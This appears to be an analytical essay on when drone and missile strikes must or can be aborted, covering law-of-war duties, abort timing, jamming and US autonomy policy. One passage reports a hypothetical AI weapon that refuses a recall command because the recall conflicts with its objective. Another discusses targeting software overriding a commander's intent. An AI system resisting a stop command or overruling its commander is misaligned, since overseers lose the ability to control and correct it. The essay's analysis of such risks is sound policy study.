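Approvals can expire. If the commander approved the strike until two o'clock, the operator has no permission to fire at five past two, whatever the truck is carrying. The law sets no such deadline, but it requires current information. Sari reports that the Danish and Norwegian manuals do not accept an object's place on an approved target list as sufficient verification. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that loses its military character when the formation using it moves elsewhere. An expiry time forces someone to check the target again before the information becomes too old.

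The commander's intent may also change. Suppose intelligence officers learn the truck is about to lead them to a rocket workshop, and the commander wants to follow it. An operator who hears this must stop the attack, even though the truck is still a lawful target. NATO keeps a list for related cases, where a target is still militarily valid but commanders have restricted attacks on it for their own reasons.

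### Applying the tests to the truck

Suppose the truck is carrying rockets when the two people appear, 20 seconds before impact. The truck is still a military objective, and if it has no special protection, the law could require an abort only if the civilian harm would be excessive.

The operator must next consider whether the two people are civilians. Article 50 of the Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and the American manual has contained a similar presumption since 2023. The two therefore count as civilians unless there is good evidence that they are fighters. If they are children, that matters mainly as evidence that they are civilians, because the proportionality rule does not give a child's life more weight than an adult's.

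The decision to stop a strike depends on the harm expected at impact. Someone walking at an ordinary pace covers nearly 30 metres in 20 seconds, so two people who look safely distant now may be beside the truck when the missile arrives. If they were walking away, the same image could support continuing the strike.

There is no formula for deciding whether two expected deaths are excessive. If the crew is about to fire the rockets at a crowded town, many military lawyers would probably accept the risk. If the rockets are old stock on their way to a depot, two deaths are hard to justify for the advantage of destroying them in this courtyard rather than later on an empty road. In the second case, a commander or operator who understands the situation has a legal duty to stop the strike if the missile can still be diverted safely.

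This duty can conflict with the close air support manual's ban on diverting a missile to an unapproved place. A manual cannot override the law of war. If the strike has clearly become unlawful and the field beside the courtyard is clearly empty, diverting the missile there is not impracticable just because nobody approved it. The operator would still have to decide within seconds, on their own judgment, to break an explicit procedure. A commander who expects civilians near the target can avoid this conflict by approving an abort point before launch.

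The decision is much easier before the weapon is released. Even if two deaths would not be excessive, attackers must still take all feasible precautions to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, as the ICRC points out. If waiting a minute would let the two people leave and the rockets would still be there, the commander must wait. The treaty's term for this, "suspended", fits a strike whose weapon is still on the drone, because a missile already in flight can be diverted but not paused.

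Rules of engagement that bar strikes whenever unidentified people are present would require the operator to stop this strike without deciding whether the two are children or how much the rockets matter. That makes such a rule useful to an operator with twenty seconds to decide, although it will sometimes spare a target that the law would have allowed the commander to destroy.

### When the software's confidence falls

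Suppose now that the courtyard is empty and the missile is still on the drone. When the commander approved the strike, the targeting software gave the truck a confidence score of 0.92. The score has since fallen to 0.71, but the operator sees no change in the picture.

The law sets no minimum score. The drop in the score does not make it apparent that the truck is civilian, so Article 57(2)(b) does not by itself require an abort. But the drop is a reason to verify the target again, especially if the commander relied on the original score. If the scores were true probabilities, the chance of error would have risen from 8 to 29 per cent. A target that is 71 per cent likely to be lawful would pass Norway's test, but France might not consider it reasonably certain.

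But the scores may measure only how closely the truck resembles the rocket carriers in the software's training data, rather than the true probability of anything that matters legally. Sari warns that learned features are a less direct guide to a target's status than a feature that defines it, such as the signal from an enemy radar. The score could have fallen because the drone turned and its camera now shows the truck from behind, which would not change the legal position. It could also have fallen because the camera has drifted to a different truck.

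A confidence limit set in advance would help here. Sari argues that a system that withholds attack below a fixed confidence level can apply the legal presumption in favour of civilians, provided a reasonable commander would accept that level. If the ROE set the limit at 0.80, a drop to 0.71 means the strike must stop. Without a limit, the operator should report the drop and look for its cause before firing, because calling 0.71 "high confidence" would hide the question of whether it is high enough to fire.

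### When the sensors detect people but the screen doesn't

In another variant, the drone's heat sensor detects the two people, but the software filters them out and the operator sees an empty courtyard. On the narrowest reading of the treaty, the duty to cancel has not arisen, because their presence is not apparent to any human being.

This reading would reward armed forces for hiding information from their own operators, and other parts of the law count against it. The ICRC requires decisions to rest on information from all sources reasonably available at the time. Sari cites a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia. It concluded that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly. The heat signal was already on board the drone, so if a simple warning could have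 shown it to the operator, it is hard to argue that the information was unavailable.

A sensor produces far more data than anyone can watch, so some filtering is unavoidable. If a filter removes people near a target, the legal problem is more likely to lie with those who chose or approved it than with an operator who reasonably trusted the screen. Jensen sets a stricter standard for fully autonomous weapons, which he says must be able to cancel an attack based on evidence they receive from outside or develop themselves. By that standard, an autonomous weapon that detected the two people but could not act on that information would be defective, even though no human had seen them.

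### When the operator only has a feeling

An operator may feel that something is wrong without being able to say what. Such a feeling does not make any of the three legal grounds apparent, and if everyone else has good reason to believe the strike is lawful, the law probably does not require an abort.

The operator may still call an abort before release, because American procedure tells anyone taking part to do so whenever they think it necessary. This difference between the law and the procedure is reasonable, because an attacker needs evidence to justify killing, while holding fire for a minute needs no comparable justification unless the delay endangers someone. International judges have enforced the need for evidence. When a Yugoslav general was tried for shelling the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the court looked for credible intelligence that enemy forces were there and found none.

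A feeling that something is wrong can also be an observation that the operator hasn't yet put into words. For example, the target truck may be parked beside laundry that wasn't there an hour ago, which would suggest that a family has returned. The best response is to pause and ask what looks different. If the operator notices the laundry, the commander has a fact to weigh. If nobody finds anything, the commander may reasonably order the attack to continue.

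### Whether somebody has to be watching

In the example so far, the operator has been able to see the courtyard and intervene. Lawyers disagree about whether the duty to cancel a strike also requires armed forces to make sure an operator can do this, or whether they may launch a weapon that nobody supervises.

The ICRC argues that instructions issued before an attack are not enough, because the duty to cancel continues afterwards. It therefore says that users of autonomous weapons must be able to monitor events and deactivate the weapon in time. A weapon that does not allow this must have an effective way to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that ends its autonomous operation once it no longer serves its military purpose.

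An old objection to requiring live control is that people have always used weapons they could not recall. Jensen quotes Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who trace the problem back to the first human who "hurled a rock in anger". If the duty to cancel required live control, artillery would be unlawful, and almost nobody believes that it is. But a gunner chooses a particular place to hit, and the shell arrives soon afterwards. A loitering munition may search for hours and strike a target its operator has never seen, so much more can change before impact.

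The ICRC says that attackers cannot excuse a failure to take precautions by pointing to the weapon they chose, if another weapon would have made those precautions feasible. A commander with two suitable missiles may therefore have to use the one that can be diverted when striking near a village. Weapons that cannot be recalled can still be lawful. If the enemy is jamming every radio link, as Schmitt and Thurnher expected enemies to do, a missile that needs a link may be useless.

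Some argue that live supervision is unnecessary because limits set before launch can serve the same purpose. A commander might restrict a weapon to attacking tanks, in an area without civilians, for ten minutes. Carey's maps of zones and time limits apply the same idea. Sari cites the lawyer Marco Sassòli, who accepts that planners may be far from an attack in time and place if they define the weapon's parameters and make sure it has the information to apply them.

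Sari also finds a contradiction in the ICRC's position. The ICRC says humans must make the legal judgments for every possible strike when they activate the weapon. But nobody can verify a target, or weigh the civilian harm around it, before the weapon has chosen it. Sari argues that the position therefore implies that every autonomous weapon is unlawful, which the ICRC does not claim. He sees three ways to comply after activation. The weapon can return the decision to a human, make the assessment itself, or break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. He doubts that present systems can make proportionality judgments, so the second option is mostly theoretical for now.

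Sari still sees a considerable role for supervisors. He says that if people can feasibly verify a target better than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires them to take part, other things being equal. He allows exceptions, for instance when the delay would destroy the military advantage. Jensen goes further and argues that the law should demand the best possible application of its rules, whether by a person or a machine.

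The UN talks on autonomous weapons have not settled the disagreement. The draft text of June 2026 calls for human judgment and control but does not require constant direct control. It also refers to "assessment of legal obligations by a human", which could mean that a person must make each assessment or only that a person must be responsible for it. The ICRC has urged states to begin negotiating a binding treaty based on the draft.

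Article 57(2)(b) does not mention live supervision, and the existence of lawful weapons that cannot be recalled makes it difficult to read a general requirement for it into the text. But an attacker cannot escape the duty by choosing not to watch. If nobody will be watching, the limits set before launch have to cover the changes that a reasonable commander would foresee. Such limits may be enough for an hour over an empty stretch of sea. The courtyard would outlast them quickly, because people walking in is one of the most foreseeable changes there, so a commander who sends an unsupervised weapon against the truck needs some other way to make it break off when people enter.

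## Until what moment can a strike be stopped?

The *abort window* is the period when a command can still reach the weapon and the weapon still has room to turn away. It closes at release for some weapons and a few seconds before impact for others, and enemy jamming can close it without warning.

### What an abort does to each weapon

Before the missile is released, the operator only has to hold fire to stop the strike, but the picture on the screen is slightly old. If the video takes 1.5 seconds to arrive and the command to fire takes half a second to travel back, the missile leaves the drone two seconds after the camera captured the scene the operator was looking at. Someone who enters the target area during those two seconds is there before the release but appears on the screen only after the operator has pressed the trigger.

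After release, whether the crew can redirect a weapon depends on how it is guided. Nobody can redirect an unguided bomb. A bomb that steers by satellite navigation flies to coordinates set before release, and the crew usually can't change them afterwards. Mike Schmitt and Matthew King write on the legal website Just Security that crews can redirect only certain guided weapons, mainly those that follow a laser.

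The missile in the truck example is laser-guided. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the sensor operator guides such a missile by keeping the laser's crosshairs on the target. To abort, the operator moves the crosshairs from the truck to empty ground, and the missile follows. Crews call this a "shift cold". Switching off the laser would be worse, because the missile would land, unguided, somewhere nobody had chosen.

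Some weapons are easier to divert than others. A missile can generally change course faster than a bomb, which falls unpowered and steers with a tail kit. A weapon with a smaller explosion also doesn't have to be diverted as far. A Hellfire missile often has a warhead of less than 20 pounds, while a 2,000-pound bomb must land much farther away to spare the same people. The crew also need clear live video, so a cloud blocking their view can alone end the chance to divert the weapon.

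Two public accounts describe such diversions in combat. According to StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2009), Britain revealed that a Harrier pilot was guiding a bomb towards a Taliban leader's moving vehicle when the vehicle stopped near civilians. The pilot steered the bomb into a nearby field, where it hurt nobody, and another bomb hit the target several days later. TheBlaze's *Israeli Missile Diverted Seconds to Impact* (2014) describes an Israeli military video from Gaza in which a missile appears to turn away from a suspected terrorist after civilians enter the area. Both rely on what the armed forces chose to release, and a military has little reason to publish its failures. They are therefore decent evidence that crews can divert a weapon in flight, but not of how often crews try and fail.

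American doctrine discourages commanders from relying on diverting a missile after launch. Schmitt and King quote the close air support manual, which calls post-launch abort "a procedure of last resort" and tells planners not to present it to decision makers as a way to reduce civilian harm. Otherwise, a commander worried about people near the target might approve the strike on the theory that the crew could steer the missile away. An abort point approved before launch is useful if something unexpected happens, but it is a bad reason to launch. Lawyers also disagree about why a diversion is lawful, since even an empty car park is a civilian object, as Adil Haque points out in Just Security's *The “Shift Cold” Military Tactic*.

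A loitering munition has wings and a motor, so it can climb away from a target and doesn't need an empty field to come down in. AeroVironment (2020), the American maker of the Switchblade, claims that its "wave-off" feature lets an operator cancel an attack "within seconds of impact" and then attack again on command. So an operator can pause a Switchblade attack, unlike a missile strike. Defense-Aerospace's *AeroVironment Expands Switchblade Family with 400, 300 Block 20 Upgrades* reports that a newer model keeps the feature and can fly for more than 20 minutes. That flight time limits how long a pause can last. These are a maker's claim and a trade report, not test results, and "within seconds" could mean two seconds or nine. The wave-off also needs a working link when the munition is near the ground, where a hill or a row of houses may block the signal.

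A strike with a fire-and-forget missile can be stopped only before launch. One version of the Hellfire carries its own radar, needs no guidance after launch and can lock on to its target in flight.

### The abort window for the truck

For the laser-guided missile, the window depends on how long each step of an abort takes. Real delays vary with the crew, the link and the weapon, so the figures here are assumptions. The video takes 1.5 seconds to reach the operator, who needs 3 seconds to recognise the people and decide to abort. Relaying the decision to whoever controls the laser takes 2 seconds, and transmitting the command takes 0.5 seconds. The missile then takes 5 seconds to steer clear, which brings the total to 12 seconds.

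The last useful cue is the latest event in the courtyard that can still lead to a successful abort. In a 25-second flight, it comes 13 seconds after release, which is 12 seconds before impact. At its average speed of 320 metres per second, the missile is then still almost 4 kilometres away.

The two people in the example walk in 5 seconds after release. They appear on the screen at 6.5 seconds, the operator decides at 9.5, the laser starts to move at 12, and the missile is clear at 17, 8 seconds before it would have hit the truck. If they had walked in at 15 seconds, the laser would have started to move at 22 and the missile would have been clear at 27, but it would have hit the truck at 25. An investigator watching the recording would see them on the screen for 8.5 seconds before impact and might wonder why nobody acted, although it was already too late to divert the missile when they appeared.

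The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Total delay | Last useful cue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 s | 13 s after release |
| The person who sees the people also controls the laser | 10 s | 15 s after release |
| The operator needs 7 s to recognise and decide | 16 s | 9 s after release |
| The weapon needs 10 s to steer clear | 17 s | 8 s after release |
| A 10 s talk with the commander replaces the 2 s relay | 20 s | 5 s after release |
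| The flight lasts only 14 s | 12 s | 2 s after release |

Consulting the commander adds the most delay. A ten-second conversation uses up the whole margin, so the two people who walked in at 5 seconds would survive only if every other step went exactly to plan. If the commander authorises the diversion before launch, the operator avoids this delay.

Expecting an operator to decide in three seconds is also optimistic unless the choice is easy. Schmitt and King consider the decision relatively simple when a target in the desert has little value and many civilians are suddenly at risk. It is harder when the target is known to be valuable and the expected harm is small. An operator who doesn't know what is in the truck may need all three seconds just to consider whether its contents matter.

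The time needed for steering is hard to reduce, because halving it means the missile needs four times the sideways acceleration to move the same distance. Suppose the missile has to land 100 metres from the truck and accelerates sideways at a constant rate. The distance it moves is half the acceleration multiplied by the square of the time. Over 5 seconds, it needs 8 metres per second squared, a little less than the acceleration due to gravity. Over 2.5 seconds, it needs 32 metres per second squared, more than three times gravity.

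A longer flight gives the crew more time to react but also gives civilians more time to walk in. Schmitt and King put flight times at anything from under 30 seconds to over a minute. However long the flight, the operator cannot stop this strike in its last 12 seconds. In that time a person walking covers about 17 metres, and a running child might cover 50. So 13 seconds after release, the operator needs to know that the courtyard is empty and that nobody within about 50 metres of it might run in. That is difficult for someone concentrating on keeping the crosshairs on the truck. A second crew member watching a wider view would help, though passing on a warning would also take time.

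### Jamming and terminal guidance

These calculations assume that the link works, which it often doesn't in Ukraine. A jammer drowns out the operator's signal by transmitting noise on the frequencies the drone uses to receive commands. As the drone approaches enemy positions, it usually gets closer to the jammer and farther from its operator. It also descends, so hills and buildings are more likely to block the signal. The link is therefore most likely to fail near the end of the attack, when the operator may have the clearest view of who is there.

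Jamming routinely cuts the link between operator and drone in the drone-saturated zone along the front. A Ukrainian commander cited in Carey's Lieber Institute article says this zone is about 25 kilometres deep on each side, while others estimate 15 to 20 kilometres. Engineers have responded with terminal guidance. The operator marks the target on the video while the link still works, and software on the drone then tracks it in the camera image and steers towards it. Carey observes that the human role in such attacks often ends at lock-on.

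It is less clear how many drones can finish an attack alone. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes automatic target recognition as routine in Ukraine, but also reports that most drones still depend on a continuous link and fall or drift off course without it. Jamming ends the attack for those drones, though nobody chooses where they come down. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, but also describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. These statements may conflict partly because they use different definitions of autonomy. Following a target that a person has marked is a much smaller task than finding one, but it is enough to leave people unable to abort the strike.

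Suppose a drone with terminal guidance attacks the truck at 25 metres per second and locks on 500 metres away. It takes 20 seconds to cover that distance, so if jamming cuts the link at lock-on, the pilot cannot abort the strike in the last 20 seconds before impact. The pilot controls this drone directly, so there is no relay delay. With the other delays unchanged, the pilot needs 5 seconds to see the people, decide and transmit the command. The people must therefore appear at least 25 seconds before impact for the pilot to stop the strike.

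If the link works and the drone needs 2 seconds to turn aside, a cue 7 seconds before impact is enough to stop it, while the missile needs a cue at least 12 seconds before impact. Without the link, the drone is much harder to stop than the missile, even though it flies at less than a tenth of the missile's speed.

Some drones avoid radio jamming by unwinding a fibre-optic cable behind them. Carey accepts that such a cable lets a person keep control despite jamming. But the cable adds weight, can snag or break, and limits the drone's range, so it solves the problem for only some attacks.

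### What the drone does when the link fails

Somebody has to decide in advance what the drone does if it loses contact with its operator, within the limits that law and weapons policy set. It could continue the attack, circle until the link returns, fly home or destroy itself.

The military case for continuing a strike after the drone loses contact is strong, because the enemy could otherwise protect any target with a jammer. But if the drone continues, nobody can stop the strike once the jamming starts. Even if the pilot ordered an abort as soon as the two people entered the courtyard, the drone would not receive the command and would still hit the truck.

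A drone that circles gives the operator another chance to decide, but it uses up its battery and may be an easy target while it waits. If the jamming continues, it eventually needs another instruction. Returning home can be risky because jamming often affects satellite navigation as well, and the troops who launched the drone may not want it back if it is armed and can't reliably determine its position. Destroying the drone ends the attack and stops the enemy from capturing it intact, but the explosion and debris could hurt people below, including the two people the operator was trying to spare.

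No single lost-contact setting suits every attack, so it makes sense to vary the setting by place and by stage. A drone that lost contact before lock-on could return. After lock-on, it could continue towards a tank in an empty field but climb away from a truck in a courtyard. Carey's preloaded maps could hold these instructions, and the drone could follow them under jamming because its clock and inertial navigation, which estimates position from the drone's own movements, would still work. The estimate drifts, however, and a drone whose estimate was off by 60 metres might apply the rule for the empty field while flying over the courtyard. Carey would therefore not certify a drone to act alone in a zone where its position might be too uncertain.

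The drone's setting determines whether it continues or aborts a strike when it loses signal. Commanders need to know this setting to understand what they are approving.

### Whether the stop command works

A crew with a working link can still fail to stop a strike if they misunderstand what their commands do. During the Iraq war, a Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado. According to ARI, an American advocacy group that works on AI policy, the US Army then kept launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. In a later incident, an officer ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them, and the system automatically fired on another friendly aircraft. The officer either hadn't known this would happen or had forgotten it under pressure. Operators therefore need to practise stopping the system in every mode they might use, in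 addition to testing whether the signal arrives.

Designers can also add safeguards that don't depend on the software controlling the aircraft. Gerald Mako's *Compliance by Design I* (Lieber Institute, 2026) describes Hivemind, a program from the American company Shield AI that pilots uncrewed aircraft. Independent monitors are supposed to keep the AI within preset limits, even when conditions deteriorate. Mako relies largely on the developers' descriptions of their products, and warns that proprietary software is difficult to validate fully under electronic attack. Such a monitor could help enforce a boundary when the link fails, but it would have no information about the two people in the courtyard unless a sensor detected them.

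Some writers worry that an AI-controlled weapon might not accept a stop command. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, call this the "stop button problem". They imagine a unit told to "defend at all costs" that keeps operating after commanders try to recall it, because the recall conflicts with its objective. The scenario is hypothetical and based on a theoretical paper from 2015. There is much stronger evidence for more ordinary failures, such as the jammed links in Ukraine and the Patriot incident. The speculative risk may still justify testing, especially for weapons that adapt after deployment, but it should not distract commanders from checking that their radio links work.

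### A minimum of five seconds

In April 2026, ARI proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the minimum for a mission if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay would be exempt. ARI argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, after which extra time adds less and less.

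ARI based these thresholds partly on a laboratory study of how long drivers of automated cars need to understand a traffic situation. Drivers and drone operators both have to make sense of a moving scene quickly, but operators must also judge whether a blurred figure is a child and whether hitting a truck is worth the risk to that child. The thresholds are therefore a rough guide to the least time an operator might need, not a measurement of how long targeting decisions take.

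On the assumptions used for the truck, five seconds is only just enough. The video delay is 1.5 seconds, the decision takes 3 and the transmission 0.5. If the operator has to relay the decision to someone else, the total rises to 7 seconds. Congress would also have to specify when the five seconds begin. The operator has 3 seconds to decide if they begin when the drone's camera records the scene, and 4.5 if they begin when the picture appears on the screen.

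But this minimum applies before the engagement, and the two people enter the courtyard after release. A commander has approved the truck, so the strike probably satisfies the rule, or falls outside it because a person selected the target. Either way, the rule would not make the missile easier to stop. The jammed drone could also comply. Its pilot might have five seconds to decide before lock-on, but nobody could intervene during the next 20 seconds of flight.

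An operator who must review ten proposed targets in one five-second window has half a second for each. Congress could prevent this by requiring a separate window for every target, but the operator would then need 50 seconds to review all ten. ARI accepts that time alone doesn't guarantee judgment, and that operators also need training, displays that explain the software's recommendations, and commanders who expect them to question the software.

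The Patriot example makes five seconds look low. In the Tornado case, the operator had less than ten seconds from detection to impact, and ARI argues that timelines this short make the difference between automatic and manual control meaningless. ARI defends five seconds as a deliberately conservative minimum, at the lower end of the range in which human judgment is possible. The exemption for urgent defence would probably cover many Patriot engagements, so the rule might not have applied to the Tornado case, even though that case best illustrates the danger.

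The proposal would still be better than no pause, because it would make a human decision the default for weapons that can select and attack targets alone, and commanders would have to justify exceptions. When the target is a parked truck that threatens nobody, waiting five seconds has almost no disadvantage. Protecting people who arrive late would require a different rule, one that limits the time between impact and the last cue that can still stop the strike. On the assumptions used here, that time is 12 seconds for the laser-guided missile and 25 for the jammed drone. A commander who knew those figures would have a good reason not to send the drone into a courtyard that people might enter.

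## What must an autonomous weapon allow its operator to stop?

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires that trained operators be able to switch off an autonomous weapon's functions. It also requires the weapon to end an attack or ask for instructions if it cannot keep to the limits its commander intended. American policy does not require that a person be able to abort every attack, and neither requirement clearly applies when an attack stays within its limits but the scene changes, such as when two people walk into a targeted courtyard.

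The current directive dates from January 2023. President Trump ordered a new version in June 2026, but none had become public by early December.

### Which weapons the directive covers

The directive covers the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including armed drones with such functions. It excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, and the Department of Defense gives laser-guided munitions as an example. The directive therefore does not cover the missile in the truck example once it is in flight, but it does cover the drone and its software, because the software picks out possible targets and presents them to a person.

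The directive sensibly excludes laser-guided munitions, since a policy on what weapons do by themselves has little to add when a person steers the weapon all the way. But this means that autonomy policy doesn't cover the most dependable way to abort a strike after launch, which is to move the laser to empty ground. The directive also excludes wire-guided munitions, which probably include drones that a pilot steers through a fibre-optic cable. It does cover a drone that locks on to a target and steers itself through jamming.

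### Limits on time and place

The directive's most specific rule on stopping requires the weapon to complete its attacks "within a timeframe and geographic area" that match what the commander and operator intended, and within any other relevant limits. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing.

The rule enforces only the limits the commander sets. Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to look for rocket trucks in one valley for thirty minutes. If it has found nothing by then, it must stop or request instructions from its operator, and if the enemy is jamming its link, it must stop. But if it finds a truck after twenty minutes with two people standing beside it, the rule doesn't require it to break off, because it is still within its time limit and in the right valley. If the commander had also prohibited attacks with people within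 50 metres, the munition would have to apply that limit as far as its sensors allowed.

The 2012 version of the directive mentioned only time, so the 2023 version strengthened the rule by adding area and other limits. But it also weakened the rule. The Department of Defense wrote in 2012 that testing, training and doctrine would "ensure" that weapons behaved this way, but in 2023 it required only "sufficient confidence" that they would. The newer wording is more honest, because no test can guarantee how software will behave in battle, but it gives officials more room to decide that a weapon is good enough.

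The 2023 text also added a requirement that, before a new autonomous weapon enters formal development, senior officials verify that its design and planned use account for risks to "non-targets", such as people nearby. Designers could meet this requirement with a function that breaks off the attack when it detects people. They could also use a small warhead or plan to use the weapon only where nobody lives, but neither measure would stop the weapon if somebody turned up.

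### Switching the weapon off

Operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating a weapon's functions. The 2023 directive adds that the controls should clearly show which actions the operator must take and which the system will take. The officer who put Patriot launchers on ready status without expecting them to fire needed that information.

In the directive, "functions" could mean the search for targets, the choice of a target or the guidance of a weapon already attacking. An operator who deactivates the search has followed the procedure correctly, but a munition already attacking may still hit its target. The directive also sets no time limit for deactivation to take effect. A shutdown procedure could be clear to a trained operator but take thirty seconds, which may be too slow when the abort window closes twelve seconds before impact.

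A separate clause in the directive requires AI in weapons to be "governable", which includes the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". It comes from the department's ethical principles for AI, which were adopted in 2020 and written into the directive in 2023. A fault in the system triggers this clause. A munition that attacks the truck it was sent to attack is behaving as intended, even if two people have just arrived. However, the directive counts unacceptable collateral damage as an "unintended engagement", so a strike about to cause such damage could also count as unintended behaviour. On that reading, the clause would cover the courtyard case, but only where the expected harm exceeds what the law, the ROE or the commander's intent allows.

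Only the operator-supervised class of autonomous weapons gives the operator the power to stop a single attack. The directive defines this class but does not require anyone to build weapons that belong to it. A weapon without an override is still an autonomous weapon, but it belongs to a different class.

Operator-supervised weapons need no special approval from senior officials if they defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones, and attack objects and not people. This gives a company designing a gun to shoot down incoming drones a reason to include an override. A company designing a munition that seeks out and attacks trucks doesn't have this incentive, because the munition needs senior approval with or without an override.

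### The lost-communications rule

In its 2012 directive, the Department of Defense required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed or degraded, they could not select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The department dropped this rule from the 2023 version.

The rule did not require a drone to abort when its link failed. The drone could still hit a truck that the operator had marked before the jamming began, but it could not choose another if that truck had driven away. The rule would therefore have protected the driver of another truck, but not the two people who walked up to the marked one.

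Its removal also had a limited effect, because both versions require senior Pentagon officials to approve a drone that starts choosing its own targets when it loses contact. Under the 2023 text, a weapon counts as semi-autonomous for approval purposes only if none of its modes is meant to work autonomously, and such a drone has an autonomous mode. It also fell outside the 2012 directive's standard rules, but senior officials could approve exceptions.

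The 2023 directive dropped a plain instruction that engineers could test by cutting the link and watching what the drone did. It mentions degraded communications and jamming only in its glossary, as possible causes of failure, and requires designers to keep the probability and consequences of failures low. It defines this as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. The people who design and approve the drone decide whether it should continue, circle or return when jammed.

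### What "appropriate" human judgment means

The directive's best-known sentence calls for designs that leave people "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Judgment exercised before launch may be enough to meet this requirement. The glossary lists fire-and-forget missiles among semi-autonomous weapons, which don't even need senior approval, so the sentence can't mean that a person must always be able to step in, as many readers assume.

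Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security problems of autonomous weapons, and observed that it did not radically change the 2012 policy. The organisation wants a treaty that preserves *meaningful human control*, a phrase campaigners prefer because it suggests that a person has real influence over each attack. The directive's word "appropriate" is easy for them to criticise, because the Pentagon decides both what level of judgment is appropriate and whether its own weapon reaches that level.

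The policy's defenders value its review procedure. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons, but made a vague review process usable by adding a flowchart and a working group to run it. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 text, called the revision the first major update since then.

There is also a good argument for flexible wording, because a ship's gun facing a missile ten seconds away needs very different supervision from a munition that circles over a valley for half an hour. A rule requiring a live abort for both would make the gun unusable, and a rule loose enough for the gun would require almost nothing of the munition.

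That argument is a reason to vary the requirement from weapon to weapon, but not to leave it unstated for a given weapon. The department could keep its flexible standard and still make each programme declare the latest time before impact at which an operator can stop an attack. Commanders would then know what they were approving, and critics could dispute a specific figure.

*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the definitions need an update because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. This disagreement affects the operator's ability to stop a strike, because a weapon may still count as semi-autonomous, and not need senior approval, even when its operator approves the software's proposals within seconds.

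### Approval, waivers and practice

Autonomous weapons outside the exempt categories need two approvals, one before formal development and one before fielding. Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree to both. The first check covers the limits on time and place, and the second covers the procedures for switching the weapon off.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the whole review in cases of urgent military need. Under a waiver, operators must still be able to deactivate the weapon, but senior officials do not check that they can. The 2012 directive did not allow a waiver of the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause contains no such exception, although another paragraph still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews.

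A draft provision for the US Code, included in the Emerging Technology Observatory's collection of AI legislation, would require the Secretary to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days. The notice would have to describe the weapon, give the reasons for the waiver and state how long it will last. Congress might not learn of a waiver until after soldiers had used the weapon, so the requirement would do more to deter careless waivers than to help Congress block them.

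It is harder to establish how carefully programmes follow the rules, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, published some evidence in October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the agency's survey of officials responsible for ten AI weapons and tools, out of more than 300 in development. Four officials said their project's requirements did not match the department's six tenets for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the project after deployment. The office that helps manage training in these guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

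The auditors had a small sample of ten projects, some at an early stage and not all of them weapons, and they weren't testing stop controls. But the Pentagon would need monitoring to find out that a software update had slowed a shutdown or changed what the shutdown did, and the directive requires a monitoring regime before an autonomous weapon goes into service. The tenets, by contrast, come from a 2021 memo, and the director of the review told KJZZ that a memo does not have the force of a department instruction.

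### The revision due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which covers AI in the military and intelligence agencies. It gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. The Secretary of War is the Secretary of Defense; the department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

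The 90 days ended on 3 September. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the directive as central to an argument in Washington about whether the government has adequate rules for using AI to drop bombs. Three months later, no reliable public report showed that the department had issued the update, though an unpublished version may exist. Federal law requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, so their members could learn of a revision before the public does. Until a new text appears, the 2023 directive is the best guide to what American weapons must allow their operators to stop.

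The memorandum describes the revision only in general terms. The revision is meant to ensure that the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that systems in service should be "steerable" and "controllable". A drafter could turn these words into a strong rule that a weapon must obey an abort command from any authorised person for as long as it can receive one.

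The same wording also supports a rule that software must not block orders. Suppose the targeting software withholds an attack on the truck because it has detected two people, though the commander set no such limit. One official might praise the software's caution, while another might say it had overruled the commander. A revised directive would need to specify whether a weapon may stop an attack its commander still wants.

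Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, writes that President Trump's memorandum orders a sweeping revision of the Biden administration's guardrails on military AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring says it rescinds Biden's October 2024 memorandum on the subject. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the new memorandum leaves responsibility for AI within the military chain of command and gives no outside regulator a role. None of this points to a stricter duty to build in an override, though it doesn't rule one out.

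The Pentagon is building an Autonomous Warfare Command to buy and use these weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the plans on 30 September. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should reach its first level of readiness by October 2027 and that the department plans to choose a commander by 7 January. Vincent does not list a revised directive among the milestones. The Army's own targets include faster delivery of "autonomous fires", or artillery and missiles with more autonomy, by the 2028 financial year, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

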